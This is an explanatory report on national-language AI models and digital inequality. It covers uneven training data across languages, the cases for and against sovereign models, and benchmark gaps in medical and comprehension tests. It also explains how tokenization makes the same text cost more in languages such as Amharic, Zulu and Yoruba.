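# National-language AI models and digital inequality

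## Languages, training data and the promise of national models

A national-language AI model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a country's own institutions build for the language or languages spoken there. India, South Korea, Singapore, Switzerland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates all have at least one. The leading chatbots still work better in English than in most other languages, so people who know no English get less out of them. Supporters present national models as a remedy for this form of digital inequality. Critics answer that a model for a national language may do little for the country's other languages. Much of the disagreement stems from how language models learn a language.

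### How a model acquires a language

A language model continues text. A fixed program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model then uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Training thus lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. The model learns spelling, word order and facts about the world because they help it predict text; developers supply no grammar or dictionary.

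Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and teaches the model to respond to requests. It uses much less data, often examples of instructions with good answers. The model has learned most of its vocabulary and general knowledge by then, and any gaps mostly remain.

A model trained on little text in a language has few chances to correct its errors, especially on rare words and local facts. Some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others (cross-lingual transfer), but the amount of text still matters a great deal. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions built from a database of 192 grammatical features in 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns in a given language. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose correctly 36.7%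 of the time. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than its region or family. GPT-4o is an old model, and knowing facts about a language's grammar differs from being able to write in it. But the paper also cites a test of grammatical agreement in 101 languages, which is closer to actual use, and there too accuracy was higher for languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

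### How much of the web is in English

English accounted for 49.5% of websites in September 2026, according to W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technologies. Spanish followed with 6.0% and German with 5.9%. Only about 5% of the world's people speak English as their first language.

The figure of one half is probably too high, because W3Techs counts websites, not pages, and gives each site a single language. *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias*, from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, shows the effect with an imaginary web of five sites: one in English; one in English and French; one in English, French and Spanish; one in French; and one in Spanish. If every site with an English version counts as English, English has three of the five sites, or 60%. But the sites have eight language versions in total, and only three, or 37.5%, are English. Dividing the English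 share by the average number of versions per site (here 1.6) corrects for this. OBDILCI roughly estimates that the sites W3Techs samples have an average of 2 versions, which would bring English down to about 25% of the web.

Even if English made up only a quarter of the web, that would be five times its native speakers' share of the world's population. The gap is smaller if second-language speakers are counted, since OBDILCI's *English@Web* estimates that about 1.5 billion people speak English. But this does not help the billions who speak none. A model's training data can also lean much further towards English than the web does. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that English made up roughly 92–95% of the training data of GPT-3 and Llama 3, two influential American models, though both are now old.

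### Low-resource languages

The usual way to rank languages by their data comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorts languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled data they have, counting Wikipedia pages for the first and entries in two large research catalogues for the second. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added the answers a program should learn. The count for class 3 below comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which reprints the scheme.

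| Class | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some plain text, almost nothing labelled | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Much plain text, too little labelled | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
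| 4, "Underdogs" | Much plain text, less labelled than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Korean, Dutch |
| 5, "Winners" | Much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The 25 languages in the top two classes have about 4.1 billion speakers, and the 2,413 in the bottom two have about 2 billion. The classes describe the situation in 2020, and Wikipedia is a crude measure of how much text a language has. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for using the amount of text in Common Crawl instead.

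A language is "low-resource" if little data is available in it, regardless of how many people speak it. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The research catalogues listed 69 items with Dutch data and two with Somali.

The same mismatch appears in the models developers build. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (on logarithmic scales). Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million,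 had ten. Official status seems to matter more. When languages are ranked by number of models, the number drops much more steeply after about the 116th place, and nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies. These counts show where developers have put effort, but a language may have many models that are all poor.

A shortage of training text also tends to perpetuate itself. Ta and Turner Lee (2023) point out in *How language gaps constrain generative AI development* that people whose language has few digital services write less online, which leaves less text for the next round of training. They add that speakers of non-standard dialects of English or German face the same problem, even though those languages have plenty of text overall.

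### What makes a model national

A global model serves many languages and countries, and usually comes from a leading American or Chinese laboratory. A language-specific model serves mainly one language or a small group of related ones. A national model is a language-specific model that domestic institutions build, usually with state support, as an alternative to the global ones. Politicians and companies often call it "sovereign", a word with no agreed definition. Chae and colleagues reviewed policy reports, industry memos and interviews to see how people use the word, and settled on three criteria for a sovereign model: its developers are domestic and close to the national AI agenda or to public funding, its training data comes from local sources or is chosen to reflect the country's language and culture, and it is presented as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

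Some models are hard to classify. Chae and colleagues count Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as sovereign by these criteria, but people use it worldwide and it is a global model in the sense used here. Singapore funds SEA-LION, but the model also covers Burmese, Khmer and Lao, the national languages of other countries.

A model can also be called "national" whether it was built entirely or only partly in the country. India's Chariot-1, which the government launched in November 2026, was pretrained from scratch in India, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The makers of Thailand's Typhoon adapted Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, by training it further on Thai text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, describe adaptation as far cheaper than starting from scratch. A government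 that adapts a model still fully controls its own copy, though it may never learn exactly what went into the original.

### The case for national models and the case against

Researchers distinguish three levels of digital inequality, which help to show what each side is claiming. The first-level digital divide is about access to a technology. The second-level divide, a term that *Digital Divide* (2017) credits to the sociologist Eszter Hargittai, is about skills and ways of using it. *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (2015) added tangible outcomes, meaning who ends up better off. A chatbot that answers in Odia removes a first-level barrier, but it does not ensure that an Odia-speaking farmer learns to question its answers (the second level) or gets a better harvest (the third).

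In *AI's English Problem*, Kumar and Mukherjee (2026) argue for national models with India in mind. Both are consultants to Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, so they are hardly neutral, but their argument is serious. About 10% of India's 1.4 billion people speak English. If AI tools work well only in English, they mostly help an urban elite that already has other advantages. A farmer or village doctor who can use the same tools in their own language doesn't have to spend years learning English first. Kumar and Mukherjee also give an example of missing local knowledge. When researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini how many seasons there are, both answered four, although West Africa has two main ones.

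The case for national models also rests on cost and control. Suppliers commonly charge by the token, and Chariot-1's developers say its tokenizer needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's. South Korea has promised a free domestic chatbot, partly to overcome the digital divide, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). There, the barrier is the subscription fee more than the language. A government that buys access to a foreign model also depends on a company under another country's laws. BharatGen, another Indian project, releases its models as public goods, which courts and hospitals can run on their own machines without an internet connection, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Bets Big On Public Digital Infrastructure Model For AI With BharatGen*. If all of this holds, a national model gives people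 a cheaper tool with knowledge of their country that no foreign supplier can switch off.

The first objection to national models is their quality. National developers usually have less money and computing power than the global laboratories, and Chae and colleagues found that Korean, Thai and Nordic models scored below GPT-4o on questions about their own societies. When a national model fails, people who know English can use another one, but those who do not, whom the model was meant to help, have no alternative. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has partly accepted this point, saying that users will switch to a domestic service only if it is better than the foreign ones.

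Much public spending on national models goes to languages that have states, schools and publishers behind them. Korean, for example, is already in class 4. In *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI*, Roche (2024) doubts that AI will make any real difference to the thousands of communities under pressure to adopt a dominant language. A better model of that dominant language could add to the pressure. In *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, Olofsson (2026) objects that adding a language to a model gives its speakers no say in how the system represents them or what counts as working. This objection applies to national ministries as much as to technology companies.

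Supporters have a fair reply about funding. In *AI Has a Language Problem*, Schlaepfer calls large investment in thousands of languages unrealistic and asks governments for clear criteria on which should come first. Starting with the most widely spoken languages is a defensible criterion, though it leaves the smallest communities until last.

### Two gaps

The two sides are often talking about different gaps. One is between English and every other language, and the other is among those other languages, including those within a single country. The term "non-English" covers both French, which global models handle well, and Dahalo, which has almost no training data. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* lists Hindi and Chinese with English as languages in which AI works well, and counts 4 billion people whose languages and local conditions AI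 represents poorly.

The difference can be just as large within one country. The Navhind Times' *Centre launches AI model for 22 Indian languages* (2025) reports that the Indian minister Jitendra Singh said BharatGen would "understand and serve every Indian". Occhini and colleagues count about 456 languages spoken in India. BharatGen's 22 may well reach most of the population, but they are fewer than one in twenty of the country's languages. Indonesia has more than 700 languages, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that a model announced by two Indonesian companies covers Indonesian and five local languages.

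A national model can narrow the gap between a country's national language and English while widening the gap between the national language and minority languages. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, AI tools score 90 out of 100 in English, 60 in the national language and 30 in a minority language. A new national model then raises the national language's score to 80, while the minority language stays at 30. The gap between English and the national language shrinks from 30 points to 10, but the gap between the national and minority languages grows from 30 points to 50.

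Minority-language speakers have tools no worse than before, and those who also speak the national language benefit from the national model. But they lose if a ministry moves its services to an assistant they cannot use, or if their children have another reason to stop speaking the minority language at home. Joshi and colleagues worried about a similar drift of speakers from class 0 languages to class 5 languages.

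The technology does not make this outcome certain. Chariot-1 converts 12 Indian scripts into one shared alphabet so that training in one language can help with related languages, and smaller languages might benefit too. Public policy matters at least as much. Occhini and colleagues found unusually many models for Inari, North and South Saami, minority languages of the Nordic countries with very few speakers, and they credit the European Union's support for minority languages. They also found that every language other than English had been left behind in the United States and Australia, even though both countries have plenty of money and engineers.

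## How far models still perform worse outside English

Some 2026 models do as well in Hindi as in French on translated exam questions. But in a 2026 study, nine of 14 models scored at least 20 percentage points lower on medical questions in Zulu than in English. The gap depends on the language, the model and the test, and no testing method captures all of it.

### How researchers measure the gap

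The most common way to measure the gap is to translate an English test, usually MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. OpenAI's MMMLU translates these questions into 14 other languages, and Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that OpenAI used professional translators. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. MMLU-ProX starts from a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Since every language gets the same questions, a model's English score minus its Yoruba score gives the gap in percentage points.

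The difference between a model's scores on an English test and on its translation measures the language gap only if the translation is as clear as the original. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUBENCH*, had people rate 100 MMMLU questions in each of nine languages. On a five-point scale for preserving the meaning, the German and French versions scored 5.00 and the Japanese version 4.13. For natural wording without stray English, the Japanese version scored 3.73. A model that reads Japanese perfectly could therefore still lose points on the Japanese test. The nine languages were all European, East Asian or Southeast Asian, so the study does not show how good the Yoruba or Bengali translations are.

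Translating a benchmark also doesn't change its subject matter. MMLU has a section on US history and another that draws on American law, and these questions still test knowledge of the United States when they are translated into Yoruba. When Han and colleagues built a translated benchmark in 61 languages, they had GPT-4o flag questions whose correct answer might change in another culture, and it flagged only about 2% of the MMLU items. A question about the US Constitution passes such a filter because its answer is the same everywhere, even if the question matters little to a student in Nigeria.

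Language may also make unusually little difference to MMLU scores. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU in other languages than in English, but 10 to 11 points lower on tests of common sense, resolving ambiguous pronouns and judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its scores are now out of date. But developers still report mainly results on translated versions of MMLU for their newest models, which may make the gap look smaller than it is for other tasks.

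Locally written tests avoid the problems of translation. INCLUDE collects questions from exams in the countries where people speak each language, so answering them requires knowledge of local law, history and customs. But Han and colleagues point out that the questions do not match across languages. If a model scores 85% in Greek and 75% in Tamil, it may be worse at Tamil, or the Tamil exam may be harder. Researchers can use INCLUDE to compare two models in Tamil, but not to measure how much worse either model performs in Tamil than in English.

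Both kinds of test are usually multiple choice. A model can choose the right answers and still write clumsy or incorrect sentences in the language, and writing is what a chatbot's users see. Speakers of the language can rate the model's writing directly, but this is slow and expensive, and raters often disagree. Researchers therefore commonly have another language model grade the answers, then compare a sample of its grades with those given by people. The grading model may itself be weak in the language, or may give higher grades to answers that closely match the wording of the reference answer.

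### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (2026) combines these methods and checks its translations unusually thoroughly. The HealMed Research Team chose 1,000 English examples from nine medical datasets and used machine translations of them in eight languages. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language then reviewed every translation, the first correcting it and the second checking the corrections. Some examples are exam questions with fixed options, some require the model to judge whether one clinical statement follows from another, and the rest require a written answer.

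The team tested 14 models on the first two formats. Five were commercial, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Six were general-purpose models that anyone can download, and three were specialised for medicine. Ten of them also wrote open answers, which another language model graded from 1 to 5.

| Language | Average loss against English, fixed-answer questions (points) | Open answers graded below 3 |
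|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1–6.5 | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 59.7% |

Models' scores vary much more around these averages in Swahili and Zulu than in English, so picking a model at random is riskier for speakers of those languages. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the models, was 8.5 points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu.

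The commercial models took the top five places. Their average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points below their average in the other six languages. They averaged between 79% and 84% in those three languages, and no other model got above 60%. Among the downloadable models, the overall score did not reliably indicate the size of the gap between the two groups of languages. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65% over the nine languages, but Qwen's gap was 26.8 points and Gemma's was 9.7. The three models with specialised medical training still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

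This division matters for national models because downloadable models are the ones that a hospital can run on its own machines and that developers adapt to a local language. A team has more to fix if it starts from a model that performs much worse in the local language than in English.

In the open answers, GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the six better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the other three, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both groups. All eight downloadable and medical models did worse in the second group. Across the ten models, 64.2% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, 52.7% had major problems with fluency, and 30.9% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. A Zulu-speaking patient would probably notice bad grammar or a sudden switch to English, but unsafe advice is harder to spot, and 22.5% of the Zulu answers got a low grade for safety.

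The team also kept the uncorrected machine translations and ran the models on both versions. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but their corrections still shifted accuracy by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai and 3.8 in Swahili, up in some datasets and down in others. For the commercial models, these shifts are about as large as the gap between the two groups of languages. A machine-translated test that no speaker of the language has checked therefore can't show whether the best models have closed that gap.

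On open answers, models received lower grades with the corrected questions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The team suspects that the grading model favoured the literal phrasing of machine translation. If so, machine-translated tests overstate how well models answer questions that people phrase naturally.

### Changing only the language of the text

A model may fail a question in Zulu because it did not understand the question or because it could not express the answer in Zulu. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) isolates understanding by giving five models an article to read and changing only the article's language. The questions and reference answers stayed in English, and the models had to reply in English. The articles were in English, in Portuguese as a well-resourced comparison, and in 16 other languages, including Icelandic,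 Swahili, Nepali, Fon (spoken in Benin) and Ayacucho Quechua (spoken in Peru).

The 150 articles come from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, one of the few publishers that have people translate the same text into Fon, Samoan and Aymara. The score for each answer was Token-F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer and R is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the model's.

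On questions that required some inference or interpretation, the models averaged 0.456 after reading the English article and 0.378 after reading it in one of the 16 other languages, a drop of about 17%. All five models averaged lower in the other languages than in English. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, at 0.489, and the largest gap, at 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest gap, at 0.062. Sonnet's average in the 16 languages works out at about 0.388, slightly above the five-model average of 0.378, so a large gap does not necessarily mean that a model is bad for speakers of those languages.

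Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring method. A model that reads the English article can reuse the words in the English reference answer, while a model that reads Portuguese has to translate and loses points for a correct answer if it chooses a synonym. The results fit this explanation. Portuguese had a gap of 0.061, most of the total, even though current models handle the language well. The gap was also much wider on questions about facts stated in the text than on questions about the article's purpose.

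Comparing the other languages with Portuguese is therefore safer, since a model has to translate in both cases. Measured this way, the average gap shrank to 0.016. Ayacucho Quechua (0.059), Aymara (0.048) and Fon (0.043) lagged clearly behind. Swahili did slightly better than Portuguese despite its small amount of data. Languages in the lower classes of Joshi and colleagues' scheme generally had larger gaps, though. The gap showed no clear connection with how finely a standard tokenizer splits a language, although this does affect cost.

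In a smaller experiment, Da Silva and Eicher had four of the models answer 36 of the questions without any article. The models scored 0.285 from general knowledge and guesswork. Giving them the article in English raised the score by 0.147, compared with 0.090 in Swahili and only 0.006 in Fon. A Fon speaker who pasted in a letter or a leaflet and asked what it meant might get a fluent answer that had little to do with the text.

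Neither the narrow range of text in religious magazines nor the chance that the models saw some of it in training seems to explain the result. The gap was slightly larger for articles published after a model's training data ended (0.086) than for older ones (0.076). When da Silva and Eicher repeated the test on FLORES-200, a widely used collection of translated passages, Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua again had the largest gaps. They also asked human raters to compare pairs of answers without telling them which language the model had read. In the 138 cases where the raters chose one, they preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time. This human evidence is weak, though, because the raters agreed very little when they scored answers one at a time.

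### A test on which Spanish beats English

Models sometimes perform better in another language than in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models with native speakers in 12 languages. Each of the 40 test items is a short scenario with a yes-or-no question, similar to "Anna praised Maria and Peter was praised by Maria. Did Maria praise Peter?" Native-speaker linguists adapted the items from English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in six of the 12 languages.

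| Language | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| Italian | 89 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| Catalan | 92 | 87 | 77 | 94 |
| English | 82 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| Greek | 72 | 66 | 63 | 94 |
| Japanese | 59 | 59 | 51 | 98 |

Two of the three models were clearly better in Spanish and Italian than in English, while Grok-3 was about equally good in all three languages. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, even though Catalan has far fewer speakers. In Japanese, all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

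The test measures whether a model can keep track of who did what to whom when a sentence switches between active and passive. It requires no facts about the world and only a one-word answer. The items all follow much the same pattern, so a quirk in how a language forms that pattern can shift its whole score. The result is compatible with the studies in which English comes first, because a model can parse Spanish sentences better and still answer more factual questions correctly in English. Moskvina and colleagues found that models tended to score higher in languages closer to Spanish in vocabulary. They suggest that tokenization may play a part, but they have no firm explanation.

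The result weakens the idea that performance depends only on the amount of text available in a language, since Japanese came last despite being in the best-resourced class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme. But all 12 languages have a large written literature, so the test has little bearing on Zulu, let alone Fon.

### The strongest models of autumn 2026

In 2024, the gap was very large for many African languages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o that year gave results on a translated set of school science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, got 80.3% right in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o mini got 93.9% in English but 58.5% in Hausa and 37.4% in Northern Sotho.

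By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It also averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Odia, Punjabi and Telugu. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, scored 89.0% and 89.3% on the two tests, respectively. Anthropic released a newer version of Fable, 5.2, in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

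A model can have a high average score and still do poorly in some languages. If it scored 94.5% on average in 41 languages and 73.5% in another, its average over all 42 would be 94.0%. A low score in one language has more effect on an average over 11 languages, as on MILU, but ten languages at 94% and one at 83% would still average 93.0%. Anthropic published only the averages for these two tests, and notes in the same system card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

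Models also score highly on locally written questions. *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, lists a score of 90.5% on INCLUDE for Claude Mythos 5. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 93.4% on Global PIQA, a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, according to figures posted by Kellogg (2025). These scores make it unlikely that the progress on MMLU translations merely reflects better knowledge of America, but they too are averages across languages.

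MMMLU no longer separates the best models well. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 92.6% and 93.6%, according to a comparison on the Hacker News page *System Card*, posted by be7a (2026). Differences this small can come from the translation or from how the test was run. The original MMLU also contains some questions with faulty answer keys, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

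Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* breaks MMMLU scores down by language. Interfaze is an AI company that ranks its own model first, with 90.9% overall. That model scores 93.0% in Brazilian Portuguese, 92.6% in Hindi, 91.9% in French and Japanese, 90.4% in Bengali, 89.8% in Swahili and 83.9% in Yoruba. The nine-point gap between Portuguese and Yoruba means that a Yoruba speaker would see more than twice as many errors, 16 in every 100 questions compared with 7.

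### Which languages have caught up

On exam questions with fixed answers, the strongest models do nearly as well in the major European languages, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indonesian and Hindi as they do in English. Bengali is close behind. This is a large change for South Asia, where hundreds of millions of people speak languages that models handled poorly only a few years ago. It also weakens one argument for national models, since a Hindi speaker who can afford the best global model no longer loses much by using Hindi for such questions. People who rely on cheaper or downloadable models may still lose a good deal. Exam scores also do not measure whether a model writes natural Hindi or understands local speech.

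Performance in Swahili depends mainly on the model. The best commercial models do nearly as well in Swahili as in better-resourced languages, while eight of the 14 models in *HealMed* lost at least 10 points. Models differ even more in Zulu. One model that does well in Swahili still does worse in Yoruba. Performance is much worse in Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua, even though da Silva and Eicher tested only recent models.

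Most languages have no comparable scores. HealMed's "lower-resource" languages are Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which Joshi and colleagues place in the middle of their classification. Da Silva and Eicher include languages with fewer resources, but only six of the more than 2,400 in the bottom two classes. MILU covers ten Indian languages, fewer than half of the 22 that BharatGen covers, and omits Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers.

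Of the tests in this group, only the one by Arčon and colleagues comes close to covering the world's languages, with questions about the grammar of 2,660 of them. GPT-4o scored 36.7%, and a program that ignored the language in question and always gave the most common answer worldwide would have scored higher. The models did best on questions about vocabulary and among their worst on questions about sound systems, partly, the researchers think, because people write less about sound systems online. The test covers facts about languages, not their use, so a health ministry would still need Bhojpuri speakers to check whether a chatbot would give a Bhojpuri-speaking patient good advice.

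## Why the same text costs more in some languages

Most suppliers charge by the token, so a model that answers equally well in two languages can still cost several times as much to use in one of them. With the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5, a text in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, takes about six times as many tokens as the same text in English.

### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

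Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method that began in data compression. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a training text. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate it with the phrase "she shakes shoes":

1. The phrase starts as 16 tokens: 14 letters and two spaces.
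2. The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, more often than any other, so "sh" becomes a token. This leaves 13 tokens.
3. A space followed by "sh" occurs twice, so the two become one token. This leaves 11.
4. The pair "e" and "s" also occurs twice, so "es" becomes a token. This leaves nine.

No pair now occurs more than once, so the algorithm stops. On a large body of text, it continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. By then the vocabulary includes many whole words. The tokenizer later applies the same merges to every text it receives.

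If the training text is mostly English, most of the merges produce English words and word parts. A Zulu word contains few of these sequences, so it stays split into short pieces. Text in scripts that hardly occur in the training text is split even more finely. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, because any script can be stored as bytes. An English letter takes one byte, an Amharic character takes three, and a letter of N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa, takes two. If the tokenizer has no merges for its script, an Amharic character becomes three tokens, while a common English word often becomes one.

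A tokenizer's large vocabulary helps only if enough of its tokens suit the language. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) looked at how six tokenizers split Ukrainian legal terms. Llama 3.3's tokenizer, with 128,000 tokens, split *vidpovidalnist* ("responsibility") into four pieces. Qwen3's has a larger vocabulary of 151,000 tokens but split the word into nine pieces, six of them single letters.

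### Measuring the difference

The usual measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

F = tokens / words

Dividing a language's fertility by that of English gives a premium:

P = F(language) / F(English)

GPT-5's tokenizer uses 1.22 tokens per word in English and 8.97 in Amharic, so P is about 7.4.

Researchers compare languages using parallel texts, which are translations of the same content, because fertility, the number of tokens per word, also depends on the subject. With Llama 4's tokenizer, Ovcharov found 2.16 tokens per word in Ukrainian news and 2.52 in Ukrainian Wikipedia articles, which contain more names and technical terms. Comparing Ukrainian Wikipedia with English news would therefore overstate the extra cost of Ukrainian.

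*The African Language Tax* (Somide, June 2026) is an audit of 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers. The main set of parallel sentences covered 19 of the languages, all of which had a premium above 1 on every tokenizer. The median premium on GPT-5's tokenizer was 1.88. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.69 | 1.51 |
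| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.34 | 2.07 |
| Zulu | 2.90 | 2.26 | 2.87 | 2.59 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 5.16 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 5.96 | 8.73 |
| Mean of 19 languages | 3.31 | 2.70 | 2.63 | 2.38 |

Gemma 4, a downloadable model from Google, has the lowest mean, mainly because it handles the Ethiopic script of Amharic and Tigrinya much better. GPT-5's tokenizer is more efficient than Gemma 4's for Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. N'Ko has gained almost nothing from larger vocabularies. Ten of the 11 tokenizers gave it a premium between 8.6 and 8.9, probably because they all break it into single bytes. Only Qwen 3 did noticeably better, and its vocabulary is smaller than Gemma 4's.

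A language with official status and a large written literature can also have a high premium. Ovcharov measured tokens per word in English and 24 other European languages, nearly all official languages of the European Union. Averaged over six tokenizers, English needed 1.23 tokens per word, Spanish 1.46, Polish 2.25, and Greek and Maltese about 3.1, or 2.5 times the English figure. Ukrainian needed 2.66, about 18% more than Polish. Since the two languages have similarly complex grammar, Ovcharov attributes the difference to a shortage of Ukrainian training text.

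In their August 2026 audit, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel tested a practical use, helping beginners with the programming language Python. They translated 120 short texts about programming errors into five languages and counted the tokens. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 2.09 times and Yoruba 2.37 times. On two older downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, Bengali needed about 4.5 times as many. A school that chooses a downloadable model to avoid fees may therefore need far more computing per lesson. Speakers checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations, so the other figures are less certain. The texts also kept error names such as "TypeError" in English, which lowers the ratios. Among the longer texts, those almost entirely in Bengali script needed 1.79 times as many tokens as English, compared with 1.50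 times for all the longer texts.

Newer tokenizers don't fit Roy and colleagues' suggestion that commercial companies have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than the makers of downloadable models. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) compared translations of the same English news articles in September 2026. Hindi had a premium of 1.61 on OpenAI's tokenizer. Among downloadable models, its premium was 4.56 on Qwen3's tokenizer and 1.34 on Gemma 3's. Khmer ranged from 2.43 on Gemma 3's tokenizer to 14.32 on that of the French company Mistral. Of the seven tokenizers Serval tested, Mistral's gave French its lowest premium, 1.31.

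### Tokens per word and tokens per text

P is an imperfect measure of cost because it compares tokens per word, while users pay for whole texts, and languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. Zulu expresses in one word what takes several in English, while French uses more words than English. A translation's token count relative to the English original is P multiplied by the ratio of the translation's word count to the original's.

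Several researchers have counted the tokens in whole texts. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counts them in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The next table compares such counts with Somide's premiums, all for the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The studies used different texts, so small differences between their figures mean little.

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Tokens for the same text, relative to English | Source of the text count |
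|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.18 | 1.36 | Serval |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.37 | Roy and colleagues |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 | Câmara |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 | Câmara |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 5.91 | Churchill and Skiena |

Zulu uses more tokens per word than Yoruba, but Yoruba needs more tokens for the same text. Câmara's figure for Yoruba is even higher, at 3.14, but it may be too high, because Câmara also reports 3.56 for Vietnamese, another language with many accents, where Churchill and Skiena found 1.50 on the same tokenizer. For Amharic, Câmara's 6.76 and Churchill and Skiena's 5.91 are both below 7.4, but all three figures indicate a very large penalty.

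### Bills, waiting times and context windows

The premium affects both the price and how much text a model can take in. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the user's documents and the conversation so far. At a premium of 7.4, Amharic text that fills a 128,000-token window would take up only about 17,300 tokens in English, and a request that costs one cent in English costs 7.4 cents in Amharic. With Churchill and Skiena's ratio of 5.91 for the same text, the figures are about 21,700 tokens and 5.9 cents.

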